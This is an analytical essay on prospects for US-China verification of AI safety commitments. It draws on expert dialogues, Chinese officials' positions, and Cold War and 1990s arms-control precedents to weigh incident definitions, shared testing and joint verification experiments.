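aisafetychina's *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed a statement with five red lines at the Beijing meeting in March 2024. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also proposes that developers register large training runs with their own governments. Countries would get access to global markets only if an "international audit" found that their regulations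 met common standards. The text does not call for auditors to visit data centres. The Chinese signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the chief executive of Zhipu (Z.ai).

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, went further. It asks developers to satisfy their own governments, and it also proposes international funds for research on verification methods, which states might eventually use to check one another's declarations of large training runs. It lists methods such as independent audits, record-keeping software and "hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips". China's internet regulator objected to chip features of roughly this kind when it summoned Nvidia in summer 2025, but those would have been under American control. The Venice signatories, who included Fu, Yao and Zhipu's chief scientist, wanted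 methods that every country could trust.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists among the signatories two people from a research academy under China's industry ministry and a co-founder of StepFun, one of the companies American agencies later accused of distillation.

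The statement from the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, no longer discusses how states might check each other. It is reprinted in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) and concerns criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted the leading AI countries to build their own testing capacity and share information about threats, and they wanted a "legal compact" to require tests before the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities.

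The Chinese signatories may not have changed their minds about verification. A common enemy is easier to discuss because neither government has to answer for its own conduct. Other Track II dialogues (talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments) have also chosen this subject. In February 2026, NTI, an American security charity, and CACDA, a Chinese arms control association, called for joint international efforts to assess biological risks, including those from AI (NTI and CACDA, 2026).

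The most direct Chinese argument for verification comes from Dong Ting of CISS, the Tsinghua University centre. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) says she thinks the common proposal to rebuild trust before cooperating gets the order wrong. She points out that Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections because the two sides did not trust each other. For AI she proposes third-party tests, tamper-evident records of what a model did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the weights. She wants the checks to be continuous and jointly designed, and accepts that the designers must assume someone will try to cheat.

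Dong does not ask China to admit inspectors, and much of her essay follows the official line. She writes that American safety terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy, and complains that access to Anthropic's Mythos model followed geopolitical lines. But she concedes that a safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington little reassurance, a point Chinese ministries do not appear to have made in public.

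### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese experts stay much closer to the official position on the pace of AI development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several of them spoke around the start of December 2026 at a forum in Hong Kong organised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both published essays urging caution.

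Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, answered that "development is paramount", The Free Press Journal reports. He did not want regulators to hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which still innovates under strict safety rules, and wanted mandatory incident reporting.

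Gao would still restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, which is close to the Beijing red line on self-improvement. But even this narrow limit would be hard to verify. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the session and had signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. If developers can't tell, a foreign evaluator who visits once a year can't either, so the two countries would need something like Dong's continuous checks.

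These experts differ from officials mainly in what they will say about verification. Both agree that development comes first and that American motives are suspect. Interviewed by Lin and Chen in *From digital to embodied intelligence*, Gong repeated Xi Jinping's proposals on AI governance almost point by point. Many experts also share the officials' preference for the United Nations. Zeng Yi, who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, told a seminar in July that the UN was uniquely placed to be the central platform, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident*.

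### How much influence do they have?

Many of these experts have access to officials. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Xue, Zeng and Yao help to lead China's AI safety association. Gao lectured the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in 2018. CISS does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. The organisers have an interest in reporting a good reception, and officials can express polite enthusiasm without committing to anything.

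In the 2026 collection from CISS, Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that Track II dialogues on military AI have had "tangible policy impact". He gives no example. The most likely one is the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, since experts from the two countries had by then been discussing AI and international security for five years. But American officials had also been pressing Beijing directly for the pledge, and the public record does not show whether the dialogues or the official pressure mattered more.

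Xi's own language also suggests that the scientists have influenced officials. In July 2026 he called for "measures to forestall loss of control", a danger the IDAIS signatories had stressed since 2024. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo recounts that a leading AI safety researcher at the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Triolo takes the speech as a sign that official thinking is changing. But IDAIS can't be the only source of this concern, because China's UN ambassador warned of AI becoming a "runaway wild horse" in July 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting.

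Triolo's co-author, Alvin Wang Graylin, was less impressed by the same conference. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" still meant control of information in practice, and he found that loss of control over AI was largely absent from Chinese AI companies' priorities. He also noticed that the heads of those companies reported no pressure to stop publishing their model weights, although Reuters and the Financial Times had reported that the government was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Officials may not have consulted the companies' heads. Triolo and Graylin may both be right if the president's speeches have changed but the regulators' daily work has not yet done so.

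No Chinese official appears to have publicly adopted the scientists' proposals on verification. Kyle Chan of Brookings therefore puts more weight on the official dialogue. He told an event in October that a "green light from the top in China" matters, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Experts can draft an inspection plan and explain it to officials, but they can't authorise inspectors to enter a data centre.

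### Why a small step might lead to a larger one

Governments adopt confidence-building measures partly to avoid accidental clashes and partly in the hope of bolder agreements later. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a government make a small concession, invite its rival to match it, and offer a larger one if the rival did.

The difficulty is that a government can take a small step without meaning to take a larger one. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing would keep an AI agreement. A Chinese government that meant to keep it would accept common incident definitions with a probability of 90%, say, and one that meant to cheat would do so with a probability of 80%, since definitions cost it very little. If Beijing accepts, Washington should raise its estimate only to 53%:

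0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

If the step is instead to let foreign engineers measure a working data centre, and a government planning to cheat would accept this only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 82%. Steps that such a government would readily accept build little trust, even if both sides carry them out faithfully.

Smaller steps can still give officials and engineers practice in working together. A War on the Rocks commentary adds that once two rivals have agreed on what counts as normal behaviour, a departure from it can serve as an early warning. It also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

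The best example of small steps gradually leading to inspection comes from Europe. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 and let each state carry out inspections of the others' military activities, which the others could not refuse. Moving from notice to inspection took 11 years and required a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was willing to accept inspectors.

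China has done something similar with its neighbours. In 1996 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to exchange information about forces near their borders. A 1997 agreement limited those forces and provided for mutual inspections. But China was on good terms with all four by then, and none of them was trying to stay ahead of it in a new technology.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

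Supporters of AI verification, such as amodo, take inspiration from an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions.

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified the treaty and accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. The dispute was largely about measurement. Seismic waves travel more efficiently through the hard rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk than through the rock in Nevada, so applying the Nevada scale to Soviet tests would overestimate their size.

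American officials wanted to measure explosions with a cable buried close to the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which can work from far away. In 1988 they tried both methods in both countries. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

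A cable that close to a bomb might also have picked up signals that revealed the weapon's design, so the two sides agreed on devices to block them. In June 1990 they signed new verification rules that gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site, and the treaty came into force that December. The Americans never used this right at Semipalatinsk, because the Soviet Union had conducted its last test in October.

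Scientists working unofficially had helped make inspection possible. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. This showed that American scientists could work there without a disaster. But the Soviet Union was not testing at the time, and when it resumed in 1987, it had the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. They could not measure an explosion until the two governments had agreed to it.

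### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

China and the United States have tried scientific exchanges themselves. From the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia met counterparts from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to verify a test ban and how to keep track of nuclear material. In 1998, at an institute in Beijing, they demonstrated equipment for guarding and counting such material.

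The exchanges ended the following year. In May 1999 a US House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of American warheads, which China denied. American prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan, with 59 offences over his handling of secret files. They never charged him with passing secrets to China, and he pleaded guilty to one count. By then, many Americans saw contact between the two countries' weapons scientists as an opportunity for spying.

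Cooperation on protecting nuclear material did resume in the following decade, and in 2016 the two governments opened a training centre for nuclear security in Beijing. The centre dealt with theft by terrorists and avoided weapons design. The AI dialogues have recently followed the same pattern by turning towards cyberattacks and pathogens, and this work may last for the same reason.

### Calls that nobody answered

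Dong recounts in the CISS collection that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages to John F. Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. She credits the hotline later set up between the United States and the Soviet Union with giving leaders a few extra hours several times. Barack Obama still used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

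Lines between Washington and Beijing have worked less well. Communication failed after the embassy bombing of 1999 and again in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan and the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls for about 12 hours. The two defence ministries opened a direct line in 2008, but China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The ministry said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere.

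Chinese commanders have taken other calls, including two from General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, who reached his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. American officials regard a hotline as safety equipment that should always work, while Beijing seems to treat answering as a political choice and refusing as a way to show displeasure.

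An inspection arrangement that depended on goodwill would have the same weakness, because China would be most likely to withhold access during a quarrel, when Washington most wanted to inspect. The treaty banning nuclear tests sets a fixed deadline for inspectors to arrive, which is meant to prevent this.

### Why some steps led further than others

| Step | Was there a rule to check? | What could the other side see? | What followed |
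|---|---|---|---|
| European notices of exercises, 1975 | Yes, a duty to give notice | Exercises, if invited | Compulsory inspections in 1986 |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yes, the 150-kiloton limit | One agreed explosion in each country | A right to measure tests on site in 1990 |
| US-China laboratory exchanges, 1990s | None in force | Each other's specialists, at many meetings | Collapse in 1999 |
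| US-China defence line, 2008 | No | Nothing | Calls that Beijing answers when it chooses |

In both successful cases there was a rule to verify, so the next step was obvious: if the Soviet Union accepted the cable in an experiment, it could accept it in a treaty. The laboratory exchanges produced useful knowledge about verifying a test ban, but the ban never came into force.

The 1988 experiment was also much narrower. The visiting scientists had one thing to measure, and both governments had approved the equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar weapons, so each had about as much to lose. Many Americans believed that China had far more to learn from the laboratory exchanges than the United States did, and American officials now take much the same view of AI.

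In most respects, the experiment mattered less than Gorbachev, who had accepted intrusive inspections the year before in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. No experiment could have created the political will for inspections, but this one helped settle a technical dispute that would otherwise have given opponents on both sides a reason to delay.

### Common incident definitions

A shared vocabulary for AI incidents is the easiest of the steps now under discussion. Graylin describes a session in Shanghai where speakers argued that the two countries need only a way to connect their laws, not identical laws. The countries would agree on types of incident, a reporting form and thresholds for urgency. The precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the American and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters while remaining adversaries.

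Qi has suggested that such a form could state when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how sure the sender is about who caused it, any signs of deception, and what the sender has done to stop it spreading. Chan would start more modestly, with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussion of incidents that are already public.

Agreeing on definitions would reveal little about either side's intentions, but it would create a rule if the two governments also accepted a duty to report. American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review incidents at sea. Similar meetings on AI would let each side ask why the other had not reported something. This would fall far short of inspection, but it would get both sides used to being questioned.

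### Shared tests

Shared tests could lead further towards inspection. Several Chinese participants in Shanghai told Graylin, without prompting, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Pan Jianfeng, chief scientist of the Chinese security company 360, has called for common benchmarks and mutual recognition, under which each country would accept results from the other's test laboratories.

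Mutual recognition normally requires some checking. In the international system for accrediting ordinary test laboratories, teams of foreign assessors examine each member's accreditation body and watch it at work. Chinese and American bodies both take part. An AI version would bring foreign experts into a testing laboratory, where they would see methods and records without getting access to a company's training runs. This might be the most acceptable first step for a government wary of inspectors.

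China would need to put forward a laboratory. Triolo thinks the Shanghai AI Laboratory may have the best technical skills, and its testing platform, OpenCompass, covers hundreds of benchmarks. But it also builds its own models, and he finds little public evidence that it can make Alibaba or DeepSeek give it access to theirs before release. Washington would have good reason to doubt results from a laboratory that competes with the companies it tests and sees only what they choose to show.

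### Joint verification research

An AI version of the 1988 experiment could work like this:

1. Each country sets aside a small group of older chips that run a published model, so there is nothing worth stealing.
2. Engineers from both countries install a power meter that they have built together.
3. The host declares what the chips are doing, but sometimes adds secret training at random times.
4. The visitors try to detect it, and the host then reveals the answers.
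5. Both teams publish how often the meter missed the secret training or raised a false alarm.

Each government would then have an error rate that its own engineers had measured. If Chinese scientists did not want to work in the United States, or Americans in China, Singapore would be a natural host. The head of its AI safety institute signed the Venice statement, which proposed research funds that could pay for the work.

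The experiment would differ from the 1988 one in two ways. The explosions in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk were close in size to the treaty's limit, while a few racks of chips would be a thousand times smaller than a frontier training cluster. There is also still no agreed limit on AI that the results could help verify. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the Brookings event in October that arms control is not a suitable framework at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need. That is a fair objection to starting treaty talks now, but the lack of data is also a reason to run the experiment.

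### China's new organisation and the United Nations

A neutral inspectorate would need an institution, and China has founded one, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement creating it in Shanghai. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy.

Nothing published about WAICO suggests that it will verify anything. The official summary, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), gives WAICO's aims as international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*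 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) also mentions 5,000 training places that China will offer developing countries over five years.

An organisation that spreads a technology can also inspect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has promoted peaceful nuclear power since it began in 1957. Its founding statute also provided for inspections, which countries had to accept if they wanted its help, and these inspections grew over the following decades. China has not announced a similar condition for countries that receive WAICO's training or technology.

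The United Nations is no closer to inspecting AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, but the General Assembly has since created only a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of the founding resolution, confines both to non-military AI. The forum first met in Geneva in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups there ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity.

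Graylin thinks Western countries should engage with WAICO, perhaps as observers, and take part in its technical work on evaluation. If the organisation began to accredit its members' test laboratories, assessors from Brazil or Indonesia might examine a Chinese laboratory. American officials would then learn how China treats foreign assessors, but would still need a separate arrangement to see anything for themselves.
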